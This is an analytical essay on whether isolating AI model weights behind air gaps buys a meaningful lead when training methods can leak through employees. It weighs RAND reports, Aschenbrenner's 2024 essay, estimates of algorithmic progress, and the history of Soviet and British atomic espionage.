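# Whether isolating model weights matters if training methods leak through people

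## The argument and what it depends on

Once trained, an AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a file of weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. Companies that build the most capable models mostly keep their weights private, and security researchers have proposed keeping them behind an air gap, on machines with no link to any outside network. The objection is that the people who trained the model know how they did it, and can take that knowledge to a rival when they talk, travel or change jobs. If the rival can rebuild the model from that knowledge, isolating the weights delays the rival only for as long as the rebuilding takes.

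### Weights, insights and recipes

Training a large model takes computing power, data and methods, and produces the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organization RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That gap is a large part of why anyone would steal weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, describes the same incentive as a risk to the owner, since a competitor who obtains the weights can sell the model's services at negligible extra cost.

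An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that materially improves AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the weights report, sorts insights by the stage at which developers use them. Some, such as a new architecture (the model's internal layout) or a better way of cleaning data, apply to the main training run. Others apply to post-training, the usually cheaper stage in which developers train the base model further on tasks or on people's ratings of its answers. The rest make a finished model run faster or get better answers out of it. Raw datasets and model weights do not count as insights.

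A training recipe is the full set of choices behind one particular model: architecture, data mixture, schedule, post-training steps and settings. It contains insights, but also many ordinary decisions that someone still had to get right.

According to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that average rate, a rival using methods a year out of date would need about three times as much computation for the same result.

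### What an air gap stops

An air-gapped computer has no wired or wireless connection to other machines. According to TechTarget's dictionary entry *air gap (air gapping)*, someone has to copy data to a USB drive or similar device and carry it over. This prevents the simplest remote theft, in which a hacker copies the file over the internet. An employee could still carry the file out on a drive, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include digital access to air-gapped networks in their list of 44 attack methods.

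An air gap is hard to combine with selling access to a model, because a model that customers use online has to run on machines that answer requests from outside. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect such a model against the most capable attackers, and the completely isolated networks it recommended were for training and research. An air gap therefore best suits a model that its developer uses only in-house or has not yet released. Once a model is on sale, rivals can train their own models on its answers without needing the weights file. Engineers call this distillation, and Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* counts it among the weaknesses specific to AI.

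An air gap does not protect knowledge in people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think developers can reduce the number of places and people that hold an insight, and they define five levels of protection for doing so. But they call completely isolating insights "extremely difficult, possibly even infeasible".

### What each theft is worth

A stolen weights file gives the thief what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run the model and fine-tune it (adjust it with a little more training) without doing any research. A stolen insight comes with no model, but it gives the thief what they call a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to every model trained from then on. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training method in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings steer further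 training. Someone who had learned this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they built afterward. For this reason, the RAND authors rate some insights above any single model.

However, a stolen training method is useful only to an actor with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, so its value varies far more from thief to thief than the value of stolen weights does. Weights also reveal some of the methods behind them, according to a footnote in the 2026 report. An air gap around the weights therefore protects a few of those methods too.

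*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that adversaries who steal weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that theft or leakage of insights could compress years of AI progress for an adversary. Both claims may be right, but neither settles the question the objection raises, which is how much isolating weights adds when the insights are leaking anyway.

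### The argument in steps

1. **Insights leak through people.** Spy cases bear on this premise, and so do records of engineers who changed employers and of what they took along.
2. **A capable rival who has the insights can rebuild the model.** The evidence here is retraining: how many months and how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations, the unit for measuring training runs) it takes when the recipe is known, and how long rivals needed to work out methods that nobody had published.
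3. **So isolating the weights buys little lead.** Lead is the time by which one developer reaches a capability before another. The conclusion follows only if rebuilding takes not much longer than putting a stolen file to work. Cases in which weights escaped show how fast the file becomes useful. How far followers trail without stealing anything shows how much lead there is to protect.

Few people in the field dispute that insights leak through people. RAND remarked in 2024 that a model's architecture can leave a company "in the mind of an engineer". Brundage observes that people move between companies all the time and bring secrets with them. The twenty experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most worried about human intelligence work, such as bribery or drawing people out in conversation, though this is their judgment rather than a measurement of actual leaks. Most were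 security specialists, and only one listed AI research as a field of expertise, so they are better placed to say how information gets out of a company than what a rival could build with it.

The claim about rebuilding is where I would expect the argument to be weakest, were it not for

 the word "capable", which takes the compute, the data and the engineers for granted. It also passes over tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. A departing engineer takes that skill along, but only for the part of the recipe that he or she worked on.

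### A paragraph against two terabytes

Much of the confidence that insights will leak comes from comparing sizes. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) counts a month's secrets as lost if 1 KB leaks out of the most important 10 KB of text that the developer produced that month. One kilobyte is about 170 words of English. He estimates that around 1,000 employees at a leading company had fairly broad access to such material and could probably reproduce it from memory. To steal the weights, a thief would have to move about 2 TB in a month.

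Dean calls the difference "around a million times", but his own figures make it two billion, since two terabytes is 2 × 10¹² bytes and a kilobyte is 10³. In the appendix to his forecast, the required rate of theft ranges from 0.5 to 5 TB a month between 2024 and 2027, which gives ratios from 500 million to five billion.

Model weights are easier to defend because they are large. If a data center's outgoing line carries at most 10 GB a day, sending out 2 TB of weights takes 200 days, while a kilobyte takes an instant. RAND recommended physical limits of this sort. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the size of the weights as one of the defender's two main advantages, along with the predictability of a model's traffic. But users expect to make an enormous number of requests a day, which gives an attacker a lot of legitimate traffic to hide in.

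Dean's kilobyte threshold is somewhat doubtful, however, because Dean chose it and nobody has shown that a rival could rebuild anything from 170 words a month. Some insights fit in a few sentences, but others, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, are whole training pipelines of tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 characters a line, 25,000 lines make a megabyte. 2 TB is two million times that, so Dean's "million" fits a stolen codebase better than a remembered paragraph. A codebase still fits on any USB drive, but nobody carries one out by memory. A person who leaves can remember the idea, but the recipient has to do the engineering again.

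### The lead that isolation buys

The quantity in dispute is a difference between two times:

**lead bought = reproduction time − time to put stolen weights to use**

Reproduction time is how long the rival needs to build an equal model from the leaked recipe. Both times run from the day a thief would otherwise have taken the weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes among its open questions how long an actor would need to reach a given capability from different starting points. Reproduction time is a specific case of that question.

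Take an invented case. A developer finishes a model, and on the same day the complete recipe reaches a rival with a large cluster of chips. The rival needs nine months to rebuild the model and would have needed one month to get stolen weights running. Isolation buys eight months. Changing one assumption at a time changes the answer a good deal:

| Invented case | Months to rebuild | Months to use stolen weights | Lead bought (months) |
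|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe leaks on the day the model is finished | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Recipe leaks six months earlier, during development | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Recipe leaks four months later | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| One method is missing and takes five months to rediscover | 9 to 14 | 1 | 8 to 13 |
| Rival must first spend 18 months acquiring a cluster | 27 | 1 | 26 |

Early leaks weaken the case for air gaps. Developers gain insights months before the weights are finished, and staff can pass them on as they arise. A rival who keeps up with the leaks may finish at about the same time as the developer. The subtraction can then give a negative result, which is best read as isolation having provided no benefit.

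The effect of a partial leak depends on which part is missing. If it is a post-training method, the rival's researchers can look for it while the base model trains, and the search may add no time. If it is the architecture, the whole project is delayed from the start.

The delay from isolating the weights is also limited by how soon the rival would have matched the model unaided. If that would have taken six months, a nine-month rebuild from the recipe wouldn't help the rival, and isolation delays it by five months whether or not the recipe leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss the same limit as an insight's shelf life, and note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks.

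All these figures assume that the theft would have succeeded without the air gap. If it had a 50% chance of succeeding, the expected figure would be four months instead of eight. Dean reports a poll from a November 2024 security workshop in which 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030. People who attend AI security workshops may be more likely than others to hold that view.

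An actor without a computing cluster gains the least from a leaked training recipe and the most from stolen weights, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A group that could never assemble a cluster could never rebuild the model from the recipe, so the leak hardly weakens the case for isolating the weights. The concern with such groups is misuse more than competition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would carry risks similar to those of open-weight models, which anyone can download, but potentially without any of the mitigations. Such a group might still profit from a recipe by selling it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. The relevant reproduction time would then be how long the buyer needs to rebuild the model.

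## Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay: protect the methods now and the weights later

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that AI companies need strong protection against Chinese state theft of their insights years before they need equally strong protection for their weights. He made the case in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Situational Awareness, his essay series on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

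Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4's weights without the training methods would not help China much. He expected weights to become decisive a few years later, once they were the weights of an AGI, but he thought companies were already working out the methods for AGI in 2024. He named reinforcement learning, self-play (in which a model improves by competing against itself) and synthetic data (training text that models write). He thought developers needed all of these because they were running out of human text to train on. A rival who learned such a method in 2024 could still use it in 2027, when GPT-4 would be long out of date.

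Aschenbrenner's argument is about which protection has to work first. He also wanted companies to start on weight security at once, because secure hardware and data centers take years to build, and he called for fully air-gapped data centers. So he doesn't support the view that air gaps are pointless. His essay implies only that, at companies whose staff talked freely, an air gap around the models of 2024 would have protected the less valuable asset.

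An insight from 2024 is worth guarding for the sake of AGI only if no better technique replaces it and no rival discovers it independently before AGI is built. Aschenbrenner expected insights to stay valuable for a long time because the leading companies had stopped publishing, and he thought American companies would be years ahead if they could keep their methods secret.

### Ten to a hundred times the compute

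He put the value of those methods at 10 to 100 times more compute. The number comes from his assumption that better algorithms raise efficiency by half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. For a developer whose methods are *t* years ahead:

**compute multiplier = 10^(0.5 × t)**

By Aschenbrenner's estimate, two years of insights are worth 10 times more compute, and four years are worth 100 times more. In 2024 he thought AGI might be three or four years off, so the insights discovered before then would be worth 32 to 100 times more compute, and he expected some further gains on top. He guessed that US export controls on Nvidia chips raised computing costs for Chinese labs about threefold. At his rate, a single year of leaked insights would offset that increase.

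The formula assumes that the rival does not improve its own methods. If the rival's researchers improve them at half the leader's speed, the gap grows by only a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, and after four years it is equivalent to 10 times the compute instead of 100. The formula also assumes that the methods work as well on the rival's computers as on the leader's, and that the whole gain comes from things a person could pass on.

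### How fast methods improve

RAND's figure that better algorithms halve the computation needed about every eight months comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predict the next word in standard collections of text. They fitted an equation in which the error falls as models and datasets grow, and each parameter and word of training data counts for more every year. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

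That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, slightly below Aschenbrenner's 3.2, and it compounds to about 50 times over four years. The ends of the interval compound to 10 and 1,600 times, so the study is consistent with his range but is only weak evidence for it.

Later work has made the estimate less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by the lead author of the 2024 study, recalculates the interval as 1.5 to 64 times a year. The author also concedes a criticism by the researcher Parker Whitfill: the study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, and without that assumption the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

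Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used overlapping test results to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. To estimate how much capability extra compute adds, they compared models within Meta's Llama families, which share a recipe but differ in size. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Much of that spread comes from the choice of family, since Llama 2 implies a fourfold fall and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got a ninefold fall, with a range of 3 to 40.

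A rival trying to catch up may care more about how quickly the training compute needed to reach an existing capability level falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each capability level, drew a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. Averaging the lines one way gives a 60-fold fall per year, and another way gives 16-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

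Trend lines fitted to so few points can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's example is GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. The review's best guess, counting post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as guessing about 4 times a year in 2025.

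Half an order of magnitude a year was therefore a reasonable assumption, and possibly a low one. The problems with the 10 to 100 figure are in its other assumptions.

### What a rival with fewer chips would gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the gains by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern language model. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Because they overlapped, together they cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate savings. Even after adding published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain over roughly the same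 period, though they acknowledged that they had never observed a gain even half that large.

Scale explains much of the difference. After 2017, the transformer, which today's language models use, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer reached an easy performance target with 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM and a harder one with 29 times less. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate a 3,360-fold gain in compute efficiency from all the inventions they considered. The switch to transformers and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and the amount of training text account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

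This lowers the value of a leak to a rival short of compute, though perhaps by less than it first seems. In the extrapolation, the advantage of recent transformers over the LSTM grows 63% a year while compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Those rates imply that a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would get a little under half of the leader's gain, and a rival with a thousandth would get about a tenth. Leaked methods would still be well worth having for a large Chinese company with several times fewer chips than the leader, but a small group would not get much out of them.

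Dependence on scale can also make a leak more valuable. An invention that helps only in large training runs looks unimpressive in small ones, so finding it takes a lot of compute. If someone tells the rival which inventions worked, it no longer needs to run experiments for which it lacked the compute.

A more serious problem for the 10 to 100 estimate is the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the same series of transformers improves 63% a year when compared with the LSTM but 0% a year when compared with an ordinary transformer, over which it keeps a constant twofold advantage. Chinese developers already have the transformer, so the second comparison fits them better. The two changes that account for most of the measured progress were both published, so the historical rate is weak evidence of how much the unpublished methods of 2024 to 2027 would add for a rival who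 had read everything public. These findings rest on small experiments, however. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and the team extrapolated the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

Some of the progress also comes from better data rather than knowledge. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, well short of the product of the two. Patel and his co-author warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb lower-quality text.

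An employee can explain how to filter web text in a conversation, but can't pass on the dataset that way. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. A rival who heard about these would still have to pay for its own. But the rival may be able to get data without the employee. An earlier piece on Dwarkesh Podcast argues that followers catch up within months because they can distill data, though not training tricks, from a model sold to the public.

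The table shows how long it would take, under each estimate, for new methods to be worth 10 or 100 times more compute if the rate held and the rival learned nothing in the meantime.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Years to 10× | Years to 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small models | 1.6× | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.1× | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7× | 2.3 | 4.7 |
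| Aschenbrenner's assumption | 3.2× | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| MIRI, catch-up | 20× | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Under any of these estimates, the leader's advantage is equivalent to having 10 times the compute only if it stays most of a year ahead. Under Aschenbrenner's own assumption, it would have to stay two years ahead.

### Dozens of people and an hour's conversation

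Aschenbrenner thought companies could protect their most important insights, even though, by his count, thousands of people across the leading companies had access to them, with almost no background checks. He estimated that only dozens of people at a company need the implementation details of any one breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea. The company could vet those people, separate them from other staff and monitor them closely. He thought a 10% slowdown in research would be worthwhile to keep an advantage that would otherwise disappear.

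Aschenbrenner gave no source for his figure of "dozens" of people per breakthrough, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are less hopeful. They write that some insights can stay within a small team, but many have to reach engineers and IT staff before anybody can use them. The figure also applies to each breakthrough separately, so a company with twenty important methods, each known to a different thirty people, would have 600 people to watch.

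The general idea may be valuable by itself. A rival that hears an approach works can stop exploring alternatives and put its engineers on the details. Some ideas become visible as soon as the product is on sale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as a concept that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. In such a case, keeping the details among a few dozen people would slow a rival's efforts to reproduce the method, but it would not stop the rival from starting.

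His other reply is that quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street keep their edge in the market, even though several people told him they could give a competitor enough in an hour's conversation to wipe out their firm's edge. This is a good answer to the claim that a short secret is bound to escape. But it is hearsay about successful firms, and a firm that lost its edge through a leak would not come up as an example.

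Trading firms mostly worry about competitors, who face lawsuits if they are caught. Aschenbrenner meant the comparison as a guide to ordinary economic espionage, and thought that resisting a determined state would take government help. The incentives also differ, because a stolen trading strategy starts losing value when the thief trades on it, while a better training method works just as well for the second developer as for the first.

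He also told a story from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. In the fall of 1940, Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons, and colleagues persuaded him not to publish. Early in 1941, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and ruled it out. With no published result to correct him, the German project switched to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers the mistake that doomed it. Secrecy had such a large effect because Bothe's measurement was wrong, and if he had measured correctly, Fermi's silence would have delayed the Germans by a few months.

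### The forecast of leaks by mid-2026

Aschenbrenner predicted that within 12 to 24 months American companies would develop the key breakthroughs for AGI and "promptly leak them to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. The 24 months ended in June 2026.

Aschenbrenner was largely right that an important advance was coming. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the model's training relied on reinforcement learning, one of the methods he had named. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and their study in late 2025 was a reasoning model. Whether reasoning models were a key breakthrough for AGI is still a matter of opinion.

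The leak Aschenbrenner forecast is unconfirmed. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to o1 within months, which is roughly what outsiders would have seen if there had been a leak. But two proposed explanations don't require a spy. Epoch AI thinks fast progress in methods makes DeepSeek's result less surprising, especially if the company also used distillation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's results at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation. The theft of Google's AI code, which Aschenbrenner cited as a warning, took place in 2022 and 2023, before he made the forecast. A successful intelligence operation might well stay secret for decades, so the lack of evidence counts only weakly against him.

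DeepSeek's speed counts more against his claim about value. If a rival can work out a major method in six months without stealing it, keeping the method secret is worth six months of progress. That is equivalent to having 1.8 times the compute at his rate of progress, or 3.2 times at Epoch AI's. He could answer that leaks from American companies kept followers close behind, and that tighter security would have opened a gap of years. Public evidence can't rule this out, since both leaks and quick rediscovery would produce a short lag.

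### Weights that can do research

Aschenbrenner made one exception to his ordering for the scenario he said most kept him up at night, in which a rival steals the weights of an automated AI researcher just as such systems are about to speed up AI development. Someone who stole GPT-4's weights would have had a finished product but would still have needed the methods to build the next one. An automated researcher could work those methods out. He thought China could use the stolen system at once, even if it was far behind, and that any American lead would vanish.

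In that case a delay of a few months could matter a lot, because the leader's automated researchers would be at work while the rival was still rebuilding. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for making such systems safe, but a lead of one to two months would leave none.

The thief would still need chips to run many copies of the stolen AI researcher and to train what it designed, though how many is disputed. If the large gains come from inventions that work only at scale, automated researchers will struggle to make fast progress without larger training runs. Epoch AI's reviewer therefore leans against a runaway acceleration, but allows that better data or new inventions might get around the limit. In that case, where progress depends on scale, a rival short of compute would gain less from the theft than Aschenbrenner feared, and a rival with large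 clusters but poor methods would gain the most.

He also expected companies to run their automated researchers on the machines that normally answer customers' requests, since those would far outnumber the training machines. An air gap around the training cluster alone would leave copies of the weights on the less protected machines.

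## The Soviet and British atomic bombs: leaked designs and the time to build

American scientists kept the secret in Aschenbrenner's graphite story, but they lost others, including the design of the plutonium bomb. Spies carried it out of Los Alamos, the isolated New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project developed its weapons. The Soviet Union had the design by the summer of 1945 and tested a copy four years later. Britain, whose scientists had helped develop the original, needed five years to build its own.

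### What the spies passed on

The simpler of the two American bombs used a gun to fire one piece of uranium into another and start a chain reaction. Plutonium from reactors begins reacting too early for this to work, so in July 1944 Los Alamos abandoned its plutonium gun and concentrated on implosion. In an implosion bomb, a shell of high explosive, shaped into lenses that focus the blast, squeezes a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction can grow. A small device called the initiator then releases a burst of neutrons.

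Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, worked on the core and initiator of this weapon. In June 1945 he gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* by the Edinburgh researchers Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. David Greenglass, an army machinist, also supplied a sketch and notes in mid-1945, Sarah Pruitt writes for History.com. Theodore Hall was a third spy at the laboratory. Historians later identified a fourth, the engineer Oscar Seborer, who passed on design information between 1944 and 1946, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019). The AI 2027 forecast takes its rate of compromised staff from the Manhattan Project.

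Soviet intelligence had started much earlier. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes a British report of July 1941 that judged a uranium bomb feasible. It reached Moscow that October, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, first saw the report about a year later and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

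In 1945 the US government itself published an official history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report, as it is known, explained the principle of the gun bomb and outlined the processes for producing plutonium and bomb-grade uranium. It left out implosion but disclosed that the project had produced both materials. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, thinks that knowing they could safely put plutonium first helped the Soviets considerably.

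### Four years from design to test

In May 1945 the Soviet project was still small. Kurchatov and Beria were asking for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned the project into a crash program, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's documents in the second half of 1945. They were already working on their own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer.

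The Soviets lacked plutonium, which has to be manufactured. They needed uranium fuel, a reactor large enough to turn some of the uranium into plutonium, and a chemical plant to separate the plutonium out. In August 1945 they did not know where the uranium would come from. The Americans controlled 97% of the world's known supply, according to the historian Michael Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?* A Soviet team that included Khariton found 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in their zone of Germany, and Eastern Europe went on to supply most of the early project's uranium.

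The Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people in 1951, according to official figures that Holloway gave the Nuclear Museum. About half mined or looked for uranium, and over 200,000 worked in construction. About 100,000 worked at the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium center combined.

The bomb itself was also harder to copy than Khariton had expected. He first asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. By his account, Fuchs's information saved little experimental work, because Khariton's team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. According to MacKenzie, chemical engineers struggled to cast large, uniform blocks of explosive, and the electrical system for detonating them simultaneously caused further trouble. In 1948 the laboratory had to bring in an experienced mechanical engineer, General Dukhov, to lead the engineering.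 The test followed on August 29, 1949.

Gordin concludes that the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and the competing needs of the civilian economy slowed the Soviets most. If so, that limits how much time the leaked design can have saved. The designers worked while others were producing the plutonium, so the test had to wait for whichever job took longer. Suppose the plutonium would have taken four years in any case. Then the leaked design brought the test forward only if Khariton's team would have needed more than four years without it.

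### How much time espionage saved

According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Holloway believed that stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from the Soviet program. A Nuclear Museum profile of Fuchs cites experts who say his information saved one to two years, and the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that all the spies together saved about two years. By Kurchatov's estimate, one lucky find of uranium oxide saved a year, as much as the lower estimate for Fuchs's information.

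Holloway bases his reasoning on how good Soviet physics already was. In 1941 Khariton and a colleague calculated, without help from spies, that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. Holloway thinks physicists of this quality could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly. Kurchatov valued the intelligence for guiding his research, while Khariton said it saved little experimental work. Both could be right, since a team told which method works still has to do the experiments on it.

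In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted that the Soviets would have a bomb in about five years, around 1951. The Soviets tested one in 1949. Gordin points out that none of the American forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage, and the two-year gap matches the usual estimate of how much time the spies saved. The match is only weak evidence, because forecasts at the time ranged from two years to never and one of them was likely to be off by that amount.

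The longest estimates tended to come from the people with the most access to secrets. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb in secret. He knew about the uranium monopoly and the size of the American effort, but he underestimated what Stalin could force a ruined economy to do. An AI company could make the same mistake if it judges its rivals by how hard its own model was to train.

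### Britain's copy took longer

Britain had an advantage over the Soviet Union because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, spread across the laboratory's divisions. A 1946 American law ended the collaboration, and the following year Britain set out to copy the plutonium bomb. William Penney, who led the work, wrote a description of the bomb that was roughly as detailed as what Fuchs had given the Soviets, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The former Los Alamos scientists also compiled a working manual from memory. Fuchs was especially useful to them, partly because he had been memorizing information to pass to the Soviets.

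The British scientists hoped to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work", but MacKenzie shows that they avoided little of it. They could list the bomb's components, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium. They had to repeat experiments because the numerical results were still at Los Alamos. Their explosive lenses shrank unevenly in the molds, and they eventually filled the gaps with PVC adhesive tape. They also changed the design twice after deciding that it was unsafe to take off with a fully assembled bomb. Plans from 1944 had projected fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By early 1952 the program had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons. Britain tested the bomb that October.

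These are MacKenzie's approximate dates for the first five countries to test a bomb:

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Copied a design? | Staff who had designed an earlier bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

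France, with no design to copy, took as long as Britain, which had the design and people who had worked on it. The British scientists' experience may still have helped. Britain had fewer resources for producing plutonium than the superpowers, and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff. France started later and had more published science to draw on. With so few cases, differences like these could easily hide a saving of a year or two.

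### MacKenzie and Spinardi on tacit knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. They thought that if every designer retired without training a successor, later builders would have to reinvent much of the bomb, even if they had the documents.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence includes the slow British and Soviet copies and the growth of Los Alamos. In 1942 the laboratory's future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of around 3,000. Modern designers also told MacKenzie and Spinardi that computer programs could not replace judgment. The historian Michael Aaron Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of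 WMD* that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer.

MacKenzie acknowledges several weaknesses in the argument. The bomb builders may have lacked ordinary metallurgical and engineering knowledge that could have been written down, and that a better-placed spy could have stolen. Designers who opposed a ban on nuclear tests had a reason to stress skills that only testing could maintain, although colleagues who favored a ban did not dispute the point. Every country's first test also seems to have worked, which would be surprising if the necessary skills were confined to the original laboratory. Finally, nearly every program had to produce its own fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that explodes), so the dates can't show how long the design work alone would have taken.

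The Soviet Union, France and China all built atomic bombs without recruiting anyone who had designed an earlier one. So a lack of tacit knowledge didn't make it impossible, and Dennis calls it a "show slower". This lack may also matter less once a team has some experience. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than the Americans had. Companies that have already trained large AI models may be in a similar position when they hear about a rival's next method.

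### How far the comparison with AI holds

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi, who define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and copy impersonally, for example in "computer files". Model weights fit that definition, and a copy of the file does everything the original does. Fuchs's sketch, by contrast, described a bomb that still had to be built, and a spy who stole a finished bomb would have had only that one.

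The United States therefore had the equivalent of isolated weights without having to try. The Soviets got the design before the first American test and still needed four years to build a bomb. If Fuchs had been able to carry out a file that any suitable machine could turn into a bomb, the American monopoly could have ended in 1945. In this case, at least, it mattered a great deal that the bomb itself could not leak, even though its design had.

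But the Soviet Union spent most of those four years getting things whose equivalents a large AI company already has. In 1945 it was like a group that knows how to train a model but has no chips. A rival with a cluster is more like a bomb program that already has fissile material, and there are two rough examples of that.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with access to the national stockpile and to everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and one explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the bomb. Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955, but it had chosen to try new designs, so its record is weak evidence of how fast it could have copied an old one.

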